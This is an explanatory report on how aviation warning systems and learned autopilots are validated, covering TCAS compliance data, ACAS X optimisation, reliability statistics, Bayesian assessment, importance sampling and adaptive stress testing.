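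The same arithmetic applies to the hard-landing models described earlier. FlightLLM with DeepSeek caught 64 percent of the hard landings in its test and gave unneeded alerts on 7 percent of the normal ones. About 40 percent of the test landings were hard, so 36 of the model's 42 alerts were right. At the same two rates on the original flights, where 1 landing in 134 was hard, only about 1 alert in 16 would be right. Real emergencies are much rarer than hard landings, so at these rates an even smaller share of emergency alerts would be right.

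A monitor's error rate also depends on whether researchers count errors per flight or per check. A monitor that checks once a second makes 7,200 checks on a two-hour flight. If its errors were independent, a limit of one unneeded alert per 100,000 flights would allow only one in 720 million checks. In practice errors come in clusters, so the requirement is less strict, but a high accuracy score on individual data samples is a poor guide to how often a crew would hear an unneeded alert.

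A developer can measure the unneeded-alert rate much more easily than the catch rate. About 300,000 safe flights without an alert would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the unneeded-alert rate is below 1 in 100,000, and a large airline flies that many in a year. To show with the same confidence that the system catches at least 99 percent of dangers, the developer would need about 300 dangerous flights without a miss. If 1 flight in 100,000 is dangerous, it would take about 30 million flights to collect them.

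A warning system can be well designed even if few of its alerts turn out to be needed. If a missed alert is 1,000 times as bad as an unneeded one, the system should alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds about 1 in 1,000, and most of its alerts will then be unneeded. This reasoning holds only while unneeded alerts do little harm. An engineer on ACAS X, a newer collision-avoidance system, told the Flight Safety Foundation that designers could make a system perfectly safe by having it alert all the time. In practice, such a system would not be safe, because pilots would stop listening to it.

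### How pilots respond to a system that alerts too often

The best evidence on how pilots respond to warnings comes from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large airliners carry worldwide. TCAS uses hand-written rules and has no learned components. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and projects their flight paths and its own aircraft's path forward in straight lines. If another aircraft will soon come too close, TCAS gives the pilots a resolution advisory, a spoken and displayed instruction such as "Climb, climb".

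Most TCAS resolution advisories concern aircraft that are already safely separated. *Characterization and Analysis of Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance Resolution Advisories* (Olszta and Olson, 2011) examined 36,689 advisories from five busy American areas. About 66 percent involved aircraft passing 500 feet apart vertically, which is normal spacing in the United States between an aircraft on an instrument flight plan and one flying visually. Another 7 percent involved the normal 1,000-foot spacing between two aircraft on instrument flight plans. TCAS can alert in the 500-foot cases because its vertical threshold is at least 600 feet. It can alert in the 1,000-foot cases because it can't tell that a climbing or descending pilot intends to level off.

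These are nuisance alerts in the sense that the system worked as designed and there was no risk of collision. However, Olszta and Olson found that about 85 percent of the advisories in these two groups required little or no change of flight path. Many only told the pilots not to climb or descend towards the other aircraft. The researchers considered this information useful, so whether an alert is unneeded is partly a matter of judgement.

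Two studies have used radar recordings to check whether pilots follow TCAS instructions. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) assessed 1,176 advisories in Europe that lasted at least 8 seconds. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) used 80,955 US instructions to climb or descend.

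| Advisories | What counted as following | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Europe, all types | Required vertical speed after 8 seconds | 38% |
| Europe, all types | Required vertical speed after 12 seconds | 55% |
| Europe, all types | Speed achievable after 8 seconds, allowing 5 to react | 55% |
| United States, climb or descend | At least 400 feet per minute the right way within 15 seconds | 56% |
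| United States, the same, on parallel approaches | As above | 45% |
| United States, parallel approaches, instruction opposite to current vertical motion | As above | 7% |

The test behind the 38 percent figure is slightly too strict. If the pilot of a level aircraft reacts in the expected 5 seconds and then pulls at the expected 0.25 g, the aircraft needs another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, so it just fails the 8-second test. With an allowance for this, a further 31 percent of pilots were manoeuvring the right way, but too weakly. But by either method, and however long the advisory lasted, European pilots correctly followed no more than 33 percent of climb and descend instructions.

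Surprise and lack of practice may explain these figures as much as too many unneeded alerts do. NLR's *New cockpit warning and alert systems* lists, among the hazards for future cockpit alerts, a crew that ignores a correct alert because the system has given so many false ones. But the radar studies did not follow individual pilots over time, so they can't show that earlier alerts caused later ones to fail, and Michalski and Drozdowski did not study the reasons. Their recordings cover more than nine million flight hours and 1,256 initial advisories, or roughly one every 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one about every nine years, which is hardly often enough to become tired of them.

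Some pilots also have good reasons not to comply. American guidance allows them to disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and are sure they can stay clear of it. On a parallel approach they often can see it, and climbing would mean abandoning the landing. Londner and Moss found that 92 percent of the advisories pilots ignored on these approaches were instructions to climb.

The evidence that unneeded alerts change behaviour is stronger where pilots switch the advisories off. Smith (2013) reports in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization for Closely Spaced Parallel Operations through Surrogate Modeling* that TCAS alerts so frequently on some parallel approaches that pilots often inhibit its advisories. Michalski and Drozdowski describe the same practice in Europe. An inhibited system can't warn pilots when an aircraft does drift across from the parallel approach.

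Failure to follow an advisory can be fatal. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in Germany. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012), in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, explain that TCAS had told one crew to climb, but its pilot descended on an air traffic controller's instructions. The other crew followed TCAS and also descended. Reversing the instruction to the complying crew would have prevented the collision, but the TCAS logic of the time did not do this.

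Assuming average compliance can also make a system look safer than it is. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters under several assumptions about the pilots. When they replaced one average response rate with a rate for each encounter, the estimated collision risk rose, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where the risk was highest. A designer who tests an early-warning system with an average pilot could underestimate the risk in the same way.

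Airbus has developed one function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace and another that helps crews follow the remaining advisories, using the autopilot or its guidance display. An autopilot that carries out advisories itself avoids the delay of waiting for a pilot to respond, but it also carries out those that are unneeded.

### What a cockpit warning must do to be approved

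The American rule for alerts in airliners has been in force in its present form since January 2011. Under the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), an alert's category depends on how soon the crew must act:

| Category | What the crew must do | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Notice immediately and respond immediately | Red |
| Caution | Notice immediately and respond afterwards | Amber or yellow |
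| Advisory | Notice, and possibly respond later | Any except red or green |

An "advisory" in this rule is the least urgent category, whereas a TCAS resolution advisory calls for a prompt response. Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for instance through a light and a sound. The designer must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. The crew must be able to suppress a faulty alert that interferes with flying, but must not be able to do so by accident or reflex.

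The rule sets no numerical limit for missed or unneeded alerts and mostly concerns how an alert is presented. The FAA wrote it to replace a 1977 rule on separate coloured lights. According to guidance from the US Department of Transportation (DOT, 2013), applicants typically show compliance by describing each alert, but more complex systems may need laboratory, simulator or flight tests.

Two of its requirements would still be difficult for a learned predictor to meet. An alert must give the crew the information they need to identify the problem and determine the right action, if any. A model that only flags a flight as statistically unusual doesn't provide that information. The system must also determine how urgent the problem is to assign the alert a category. An alert a minute ahead of a possible problem would probably be an advisory at first, but it might have to become a caution and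 then a warning as the problem got closer.

Standards for particular kinds of equipment contain numerical requirements. A terrain awareness and warning system uses written rules to compare the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground. The FAA's standard for these systems, TSO-C151b, issued in 2002 and since revised, includes tests in which the system must alert and others in which it must not.

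In one of these tests, an aircraft in the en-route phase descends towards the ground at 4,000 feet per minute. It loses 200 feet during the 3 seconds allowed for the pilot to react, and about 280 more while levelling off with a pull of 0.25 g. The standard adds 500 feet of clearance, so the warning must come no lower than about 980 feet above the ground.

The standard also limits how early the system may alert. In this descent, a pilot who intends to level off at 1,000 feet would normally start levelling off at about 1,800 feet. The system must not alert above that height, because the pilot may be about to level off. To pass the test, the system must therefore give both the first alert and the warning between 1,800 and 980 feet, which the aircraft crosses in about 12 seconds.

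### ACAS X: giving each alert a cost

Engineers designing ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, made the trade-off explicit by assigning a penalty to everything they wanted to avoid. A computer then worked out when the system should alert. MGHPCC's *ACAS X*, a promotional page from a computing centre, describes this as machine learning, but the design papers describe optimisation against a model of how aircraft and pilots behave, which produces a fixed table of numbers. ACAS X is therefore not a learned system in the sense used here, although engineers built some of its models from recorded radar data.

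The largest penalty is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Smaller penalties apply to starting an alert, strengthening it or reversing its direction. The penalty for an instruction also grows the further it is from the aircraft's current vertical speed, and the system receives a small reward for ending an alert.

The computer then uses dynamic programming, which starts at the moment of possible collision and works backwards. For each state *s*, meaning a combination of positions, speeds and any current advisory, it finds the action *a* with the lowest expected cost:

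*J*t(*s*) = min over *a* of [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + Σ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) · *J*t+1(*s*′) ]

Here *c* is the immediate cost of the action, *P* is the probability that the action leads to state *s*′ one step later, and *J*t+1 is the expected cost from that state onward, which the computer has already calculated.

An example with invented penalties shows why it is sometimes best to wait before alerting. Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If the system alerts now, a 0.5 percent chance of a near-collision remains, so the expected penalty is 10 + 5 = 15. If it never alerts, the chance is 3 percent and the expected penalty is 30. If it waits one second, half the time the aircraft will have drifted apart and no alert will be needed. Otherwise it must alert with less time left and a 0.8 percent risk, for an expected penalty of 10 + 8 = 18. Waiting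 therefore has an average penalty of 9, the lowest of the three options.

When two aircraft are at almost the same height, it can be better to wait and see which one ends up higher before telling a pilot to climb or descend. According to Kochenderfer and colleagues, this kind of delay surprised many people who had worked on TCAS for years. Their simplified model assumes that pilots take exactly 5 seconds to respond, so the system never starts an alert in the last 5 seconds, when it would be too late to help. The real design allows for a wide range of response times.

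Solving a problem with up to 10 million states took about 10 minutes on a desktop computer, and the resulting table was about 300 megabytes. In flight, the system estimates the state once a second, allows for uncertainty in its sensors, and looks up the best action in the table. Researchers have since used neural networks to approximate the tables for ACAS Xu, the version for drones.

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System for Safe, Suitable, and Acceptable* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how engineers tuned the system's penalties over fifteen months and nine versions. The first version reduced the collision risk, but it reversed its instructions nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it changed direction ten times in 21 seconds and still failed to resolve the conflict. The engineers raised the penalty for a reversal and made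 the penalty for a second one infinite. The computer had found the best solution to the problem as they had stated it, and they learned that they had stated it wrongly only by inspecting encounters in detail.

Far too few dangerous encounters have been recorded to measure safety, so the engineers used nine months of American radar data to build a statistical model of how aircraft approach each other, and generated millions of encounters from it. They then tested TCAS and ACAS X on the same encounters, with the same simulated sensor errors and pilot responses. To measure unneeded alerts, they used more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an advisory.

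The main measure of safety is the risk ratio:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

TCAS scored 3.60 percent and ACAS X 1.48 percent, which is 59 percent lower. Holland and colleagues also counted separately the near-collisions that the systems caused in encounters that would otherwise have ended safely. These account for 1.62 points of the TCAS figure and 0.81 points of the ACAS X figure, so ACAS X's own instructions caused more than half of the risk that remained with it.

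ACAS X also gave 50 or 59 percent fewer alerts (the paper gives both figures), partly because it alerts later. When two level aircraft approach head-on, TCAS begins to alert about 26 seconds before they pass, and nearly all ACAS X alerts come later than their TCAS equivalents. If the aircraft are 500 feet apart vertically, ACAS X gives no alert. ACAS X was both safer and less disruptive than TCAS in these tests, even with shorter lead times. Auto GCAS, which automatically prevents fighter aircraft from hitting the ground, also deliberately acts late.

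The comparison between the two systems is more reliable than either risk ratio alone. A year earlier, Kochenderfer and colleagues reported risk ratios of about 9 percent for TCAS and 4.8 percent for an earlier ACAS X. The later TCAS figure is probably lower because the test assumptions changed. Blajev and Drozdowski, in *TCAS RA not followed*, estimate that TCAS reduces the risk of mid-air collision by a factor of about 5, or a risk ratio of 20 percent, and add that better compliance would reduce the risk further.

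The 2013 paper came before the proof-of-concept flight test and the formal standards work. The standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE published a standard for the airliner version in 2018, as DO-385 and ED-256. Manufacturers can seek FAA approval under TSO-C219 for equipment built to that standard.

### What carries over to a learned predictor

Much of this method would work for a learned predictor. A developer could run the predictor and the existing warning system on identical simulated flights, use measured pilot responses, and report the number of unneeded alerts per flight. The developer should also count the accidents that the predictor causes. For example, the crashes in the LISA experiment that followed the language model's bad advice about flaps would count if the pilots would otherwise have climbed safely.

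The 2012 version of ACAS X gave 38 percent more advisories than TCAS on parallel approaches, because the engineers had left such approaches out of the model they used for optimisation. A learned predictor can fail in the same way when its training data leave out a normal procedure. The problem would be harder to trace than it was for the ACAS X engineers, who found a known gap in an explicit model, because the gap would be somewhere in millions of rows of flight data.

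The greatest difference between a near-collision and a developing emergency is how precisely each can be defined. A near-collision has an exact definition in feet and depends mainly on the positions and speeds of two aircraft, so engineers can generate realistic examples by the million. A developing emergency has no such definition because it could be a fuel leak, a confused crew or ice on the wings, each with its own signs and its own last point at which recovery is possible. A developer could build a good simulator for some of these, but couldn't generate representative examples of an emergency that no one has thought of.

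No published standard appears to set a required catch rate, unneeded-alert rate or lead time for learned predictors of emergencies in general. Section 25.1322 would apply to their alerts in an airliner, and a learned system that did the job of an existing one would have to meet the same standard. A neural network for terrain warning, for example, would be tested on the same descents towards the ground as existing terrain warning systems. But such tests check a limited number of cases, and a network that passes them could still behave differently in the untested cases between them.

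How accurate a predictor must be also depends on whether anything relies on it. If danger develops on 1 two-hour flight in 100,000, a system that catches 99 percent of cases misses a danger on one flight in 10 million. That could be very valuable as an addition to an alert crew and the existing warnings. But if the crew has stopped watching, or there is no crew, and every missed danger ends in a crash, the system would have to catch more than 99.98 percent of dangers to keep such crashes below one in a billion flight hours. It would also have to catch them early enough for a person or an automatic system to respond.

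### Why records from service can mislead

An airline would struggle to measure a predictor's accuracy by installing it and counting how often it is right, because a successful warning prevents the accident that would have confirmed it. Pilots' own corrections already distort flight records, and a warning system adds to the distortion by prompting more corrections.

Suppose a system gives alerts on 100 flights, 10 of which would otherwise have crashed, and the pilots respond correctly on 9 of those 10. The records then show one crash in 100 alerts, so the system appears to be right 1 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. If the pilots had responded correctly on all 10, it would appear never to have been right. A developer who retrained the model on these records, labelling every flight that landed safely as safe, would teach it not to alert in the situations where its alerts had saved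 the aircraft.

Ignored alerts show what happens without a response, but pilots do not ignore alerts at random. Among the advisories that pilots did not follow, Londner and Moss found clusters of encounters in which aircraft passed 500 or 1,000 feet apart, the normal safe distances. The pilots had probably often recognised that there was no danger. A researcher who treated these cases as typical would underestimate how necessary the other alerts were.

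The outcomes of ignored alerts are also hard to interpret. Michalski and Drozdowski found that correct responses increased the vertical distance between aircraft. In some cases without a correct response, the distance shrank considerably, but there were too few of these for a statistically significant conclusion. The other aircraft's manoeuvres and later changes to the advisory also affected the distance.

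When radar first reports an advisory, the pilot may already be responding to it, which can distort measurements taken at that moment. American radars typically update a track every 4.6 seconds, and an aircraft pulling 0.25 g can change its vertical speed by about 2,400 feet per minute in 5 seconds. Londner and Moss therefore measured the situation 5 seconds before the first report.

One solution is to use records from before the system existed. Engineers based the stress tests for TCAS on aircraft tracks recorded before its introduction, which they altered to create harder cases, and later used the same tests for ACAS X. The developer of a new predictor can still collect such records by running it on airliners so that it logs its alerts without showing them to the crew. Existing warnings and the pilots' corrections would still affect what happened next, so reviewers would have to replay many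 of the flights in a simulator. The airline would also have to decide in advance whether it was willing to withhold an alert that might be right.

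## How can an autopilot be tested for emergencies that almost never happen?

The most direct way to test an autopilot is to fly it for many hours and count its failures. If it fails at a constant rate of λ per flight hour, the probability of *n* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*n*), which falls to 5 percent when λ*n* is about 3. After *n* failure-free hours, an engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

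The table applies this rule to the certification limits for airliners. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year.

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
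| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |

Flight testing can show whether a function meets its safety limit if its failure would have only minor or major effects. It can't show this for a learned autopilot with full control of an airliner, which has to meet the limit in the last row. One failure during the test would raise the required testing from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion. The calculation also assumes that the software and the flying conditions stay the same for 1,000 years.

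The limit is not too strict. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a system that just meets it would still have about a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophic failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. At 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, that fleet would fly 90 million hours. Even if the system never failed in that time, the record would only show a failure rate below 1 in 30 million hours.

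### Debugging, redundancy and their limits

Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which is ten times as strict as the hourly limit. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of 114 years to see the first failure. Butler and Finelli then examined several ways of shortening the test.

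One approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the fault and run it again, then use a statistical model to predict how reliable the program will become. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the failure probability per input was 98 percent after the first correction and 0.08 percent after the sixth. To meet their requirement, a flight controller that processes 10 inputs a second could fail on only about 3 in a million billion inputs. If the trend continued, the testers would have to remove 23 faults, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

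Debugging slows down in this way because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also warn that correcting a fault can introduce a new one. This risk is a particular concern for a learned autopilot because retraining it to handle one failure can change how it responds in any other situation.

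Another option is redundancy, in which three teams write separate programs for the same task and the aircraft follows the majority. If each program failed on one input in a million, and the failures were independent, two would fail together on only about 3 inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs do not fail independently. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million test inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so different teams tend to make mistakes on the same ones. Three networks trained on the same flights would probably share weaknesses too, and measuring how often they fail together would again take an impossibly long test.

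### What earlier evidence can add

These calculations leave out anything known about the autopilot before the test. The developer will have evidence from simulation, design reviews and perhaps earlier products, and Bayesian statistics can combine it with the test results. The method starts with a prior, which describes how probable each failure rate seems before the test, and updates it as the test hours accumulate.

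Littlewood and Strigini first worked out what happens with almost no prior knowledge. After *t*0 failure-free hours, the probability of surviving another *t* hours is:

*t*0 / (*t*0 + *t*)

After 1,000 failure-free hours, a system has only an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failure, and about a 0.1 percent chance of running another million. To have an even chance of running a billion more, it must already have run a billion failure-free hours.

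A developer's track record helps less than one might expect. If a method has produced *n* systems and all of them met the requirement, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next one will too. Ten successes out of ten give 92 percent. This assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It also assumes someone has shown that the earlier systems met the requirement, which poses the same problem as showing it for the new one.

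The choice of prior strongly affects the conclusion when a test produces no failures. An engineer who chooses a prior for mathematical convenience may make the result too optimistic without noticing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The engineer states only a belief they can defend, such as 90 percent confidence that the system meets a design goal much stricter than the required limit. The method then finds the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

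When there have been no failures, the least favourable prior has only two possible failure rates. Either the system just meets the design goal *g*, or it is just worse than the permitted maximum *m*. If the engineer's initial confidence in the design goal is θ, then after *n* failure-free hours the confidence that the failure rate is below *m* is at least:

θ · e^(−*gn*) / (θ · e^(−*gn*) + (1 − θ) · e^(−*mn*))

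Zhao and colleagues applied the method to self-driving cars. The required limit was the death rate for human drivers in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles, and the design goal was 100 times stricter. Without prior evidence, a manufacturer would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to claim with 95 percent confidence that its cars meet the limit. It would need 69 million if it began 90 percent confident that the cars met the design goal, but 476 million if it began only 10 percent confident, which is more than the calculation without prior evidence requires.

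The same formula applies to an airliner, with a limit of one failure in a billion flight hours and a design goal of one in 100 billion. A developer with 90 percent initial confidence would need about 750 million failure-free hours. This is a quarter of the original 3 billion, but the fleet would still take 250 years to fly that many.

A test of realistic length adds almost no confidence at this level. A developer who could afford a million hours of test flying would have to start with 94.995 percent confidence to finish with 95 percent. Nearly all the confidence would have to come from other evidence, such as the design, simulation or proof. Zhao and colleagues suggest that some of it could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Someone would still have to justify the initial figure, and no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim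 stricter than the design goal.

Changing the software weakens the evidence further. In the car example, suppose the manufacturer retrains the system after driving the required 69 million miles. If the manufacturer is certain that the new version is no worse than the old one, no more driving is needed. If it is 99 percent sure, it needs another 19 million miles without a death. If it is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the original version required. The initial 90 percent confidence applied to the old version, and the manufacturer has a weaker argument for applying it to the new one.

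Failure-free tests can even reduce confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) considers tests whose results may depend on each other. If the other evidence is weak, a cautious assessor may become more doubtful as successes accumulate, because a mediocre system could also pass a long run of similar tests. Flight hours are often similar in this way. An autopilot that makes 10 control decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour of smooth cruise, but they count as far fewer than 36,000 separate tests because the conditions barely change.

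The records also have to be detailed enough to show what kind of mistake the software made. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines software that decides whether to intervene when a self-driving car is in danger. A log might show four wrong decisions out of 50,000 without recording whether the software intervened unnecessarily or missed a danger. Salako and Muhammad found that such a log can make unsafe software look reliable, even when the assessor tries to interpret it cautiously. Caution can fail in this way because, as Zhao and colleagues had already shown, the most pessimistic assumption for one measure of safety, such as the average failure rate, can be optimistic for another.

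A safety prediction is easier to support if it covers only a limited period. Salako and Muhammad describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce self-driving cars in stages, using conservative Bayesian inference to make such predictions. The risk stays small at first, and the predictions improve as safe operation continues. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, after a million failure-free hours, even an observer with no prior knowledge would expect a 99 percent chance of no failure in the next 10,000. This approach would let a manufacturer expand a fleet cautiously, but it would not show in advance that an autopilot meets the airliner limit.

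Other industries have the same difficulty. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding systems, but recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

### Making rare failures common in a simulator

Simulation makes long tests possible. If a simulator ran 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 processors, it could complete 3 billion flight hours in less than two weeks. The value of the result would depend on how well the simulated aircraft and weather matched the real ones.

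The simplest approach, Monte Carlo sampling, draws conditions at random with their everyday frequencies and counts the failures. With a failure probability *P* and *N* runs, the typical relative error of the estimate is about 1/√(*NP*). Estimating a one-in-a-million probability to within 10 percent would therefore take about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. At one second per run, this would take one processor more than three years. Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability equally precisely would take 1,000 times as many runs. Many simulators are too slow for that many runs, particularly if they have to generate camera images.

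Importance sampling reduces the number by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change:

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) · Σ *f*(*x*i) · *p*(*x*i) / *q*(*x*i)

Here *x*i is the set of conditions in run *i*, and *f* is 1 if the autopilot fails and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of those conditions is *p* in real operation and *q* in the simulator, so weighting each failure by *p*/*q* corrects for the difference.

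Suppose severe icing occurs on 1 flight in 10,000, and the autopilot fails on 1 in 100 of those flights. The probability of such a failure on any flight is then one in a million. An engineer runs 20,000 simulations with icing in half of them and sees about 100 failures. Icing is 5,000 times as common in the simulator as in reality, so each failure counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 100 × (1/5,000) / 20,000, or one in a million. Its error is about 10 percent, roughly the same as with 100 million ordinary runs.

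The method can also give false confidence. If the autopilot had another fault that made it fail on one in a million flights without icing, the true failure probability would be about two in a million. But the simulator ran only 10,000 flights without icing, so it would have a 99 percent chance of missing this fault. The engineer would then still report one in a million, with an apparent error of 10 percent.

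In theory, the best *q* would produce only failures, each in proportion to how often it occurs in service. Constructing it would require already knowing where all the failures are, so researchers have developed ways to search for them.

### Adaptive stress testing

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, turned the search into a game against the system being tested. Their opponent is a reinforcement learning agent, which controls the disturbances in the simulator and learns which ones cause trouble. A typical search works as follows:

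1. The engineer defines a failure, such as a near mid-air collision, and chooses a starting situation.
2. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance, such as a gust or a turn by another aircraft.
3. The simulator calculates how the system and the aircraft respond. It also reports how likely that disturbance was.
4. When the run ends, the agent receives a score, and it uses this to choose disturbances in the next run.

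The reward at each stage is:

| Stage of the run | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log *p*(*x* given *s*) |
| End, with a failure | *R*E, a fixed reward of zero or more |
| End, without a failure | −*d* |

Here *p*(*x* given *s*) is the likelihood of disturbance *x* in state *s*, and *d* is the miss distance, or how far the run was from a failure. In a collision test, *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The agent uses *d* to recognize that a run that missed by 200 feet was more promising than one that missed by 2,000.

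The logarithm makes the agent search for likely failures. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the total reward rises with the probability of the whole sequence. Suppose either two successive gusts, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or one gust with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would cause a crash. The pair scores −4.6 and the single gust −9.2, and the higher score steers the agent toward the pair. Without this term, the agent might report only absurd cases, such as another aircraft swerving into the plane's path at the last second.

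Lee and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search to choose the disturbances. The algorithm builds a tree of possible sequences and returns most often to the branches with the highest scores, but it adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. It changes only the seeds of the random number generator and can replay any run by reusing them, so it does not need access to the internal workings of the system or the simulator. This makes the method suitable for testing a neural network, although the first aviation tests were on systems with no learned components.

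One of these was a prototype of ACAS X, the collision avoidance system whose alerts come from a computed table. Lee and colleagues found a near-collision in 18 of 100 searches with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. Plain Monte Carlo sampling found none in the two-aircraft encounters when given the same computing time.

The researchers started the aircraft in situations likely to lead to a near-collision, and the agent then chose awkward manoeuvres for them, so these percentages are not failure rates. The useful results are the failures themselves. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to an alert. An aircraft told to climb because it was above the other was below it by the time the pilot responded, so it climbed towards the other aircraft.

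The three-aircraft searches found a problem in how the systems coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages about which will climb and which will descend. In rare cases, all three aircraft received conflicting messages, and their systems gave all the pilots the same vertical speed, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew about this and were working on it. It is reassuring that the search found a real design weakness without being directed to it.

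Lee and colleagues also searched for situations in which one system fails and another succeeds. Starting from 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 10 in which ACAS X had a near-collision that TCAS avoided, and 22 in which the reverse happened. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it alerts later than TCAS, which leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. After retraining an autopilot, a developer could use the same method to look for emergencies that the old version handled and the new one does not.

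In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*, Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) stress-tested software that calculates the path for an autopilot to follow. The software was part of a commercial flight management system still in development and was not produced by machine learning. The testing agent chose the waypoints and the wind, and looked for routes where the calculated path was inconsistent, mainly in the length of its turns. The researchers ran the software only once per complete route because each run took a lot of computation. The search found more failures than Monte Carlo sampling or an established form of importance sampling, and the failures it found were more likely to occur. The researchers sent these failures to the developers to help them correct the software before the requirements-based tests for certification.

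The choice of search algorithm also matters. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that an agent based on deep reinforcement learning found failures that were more likely to occur than those found by tree search, and did so more efficiently.

When adaptive stress testing finds no failure, either none exists or the agent missed it. Lee and colleagues could not tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft searches that found nothing. The method also looks for the most likely failure and does not estimate the total probability of failure. If the most likely failure sequence has a probability of one in a billion, but a thousand others each have a probability of one in 10 billion, the total risk is about 100 times that of the sequence the method reports.

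### Estimating the failure probability of a runway detector

*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that searches for failures and estimates their total probability. The researchers tested it on a neural network that detects runways in camera images. Two of them worked for Xwing, a company developing an autonomous cargo aircraft.

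Each test had two inputs, the aircraft's distance from the runway and the angle of its approach path. The simulator generated an image for that position, and the test recorded only whether the network detected the runway. Because generating and processing each image takes a lot of computation, the method uses the results so far to fit a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little computation to run. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which estimates the probability of failure at every untested position and how uncertain that estimate is.

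In each round, the method uses the surrogate to choose three new tests. The first is where the surrogate is most uncertain, to explore untested positions. The second is near the edge of a predicted failure region, where the estimated probability of failure is about 50 percent. The third is inside a predicted failure region, where positions that are common in service are more likely to be chosen. The method runs the network on all three and updates the surrogate before the next round. After the last round, it applies importance sampling to the surrogate, which takes very little computation.

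Moss and colleagues report that, across their test problems, their method gave more accurate estimates than other methods with orders of magnitude fewer tests. They also wrote that it was already supplementing the FAA certification process for the cargo aircraft's machine learning components. This use is stronger evidence of practical value than a laboratory result alone, but it concerns perception, not control of the aircraft.

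The estimate is the probability that the network misses the runway in one image. A real approach involves many images, and a single miss may do no harm. But successive images look similar, so a network that misses the runway once may keep missing it. To estimate the probability of an accident, engineers would have to test the network in a closed loop with the rest of the autopilot.

Two inputs are also very few, since rain, low sun, worn markings and a dirty lens could all affect detection. Testing every combination of 20 values per input would take 400 tests for two inputs and about 10 trillion for ten. The surrogate needs far fewer because it is based on the assumption that nearby conditions usually have similar results. But neural networks do not always behave this way, so a small failure region between the tested positions could go unnoticed. Ruling this out would require a proof covering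 every input in the range.

### How far can the simulator be trusted?

All of these methods depend on the probabilities that the engineer assigns to disturbances. In the ACAS X tests, many of these came from a good source, a statistical model based on a large collection of American radar data. In the flight management tests, Moss and colleagues drew the waypoints and wind from bell curves. This is adequate for finding faults, but the resulting probabilities may not match those of real routes.

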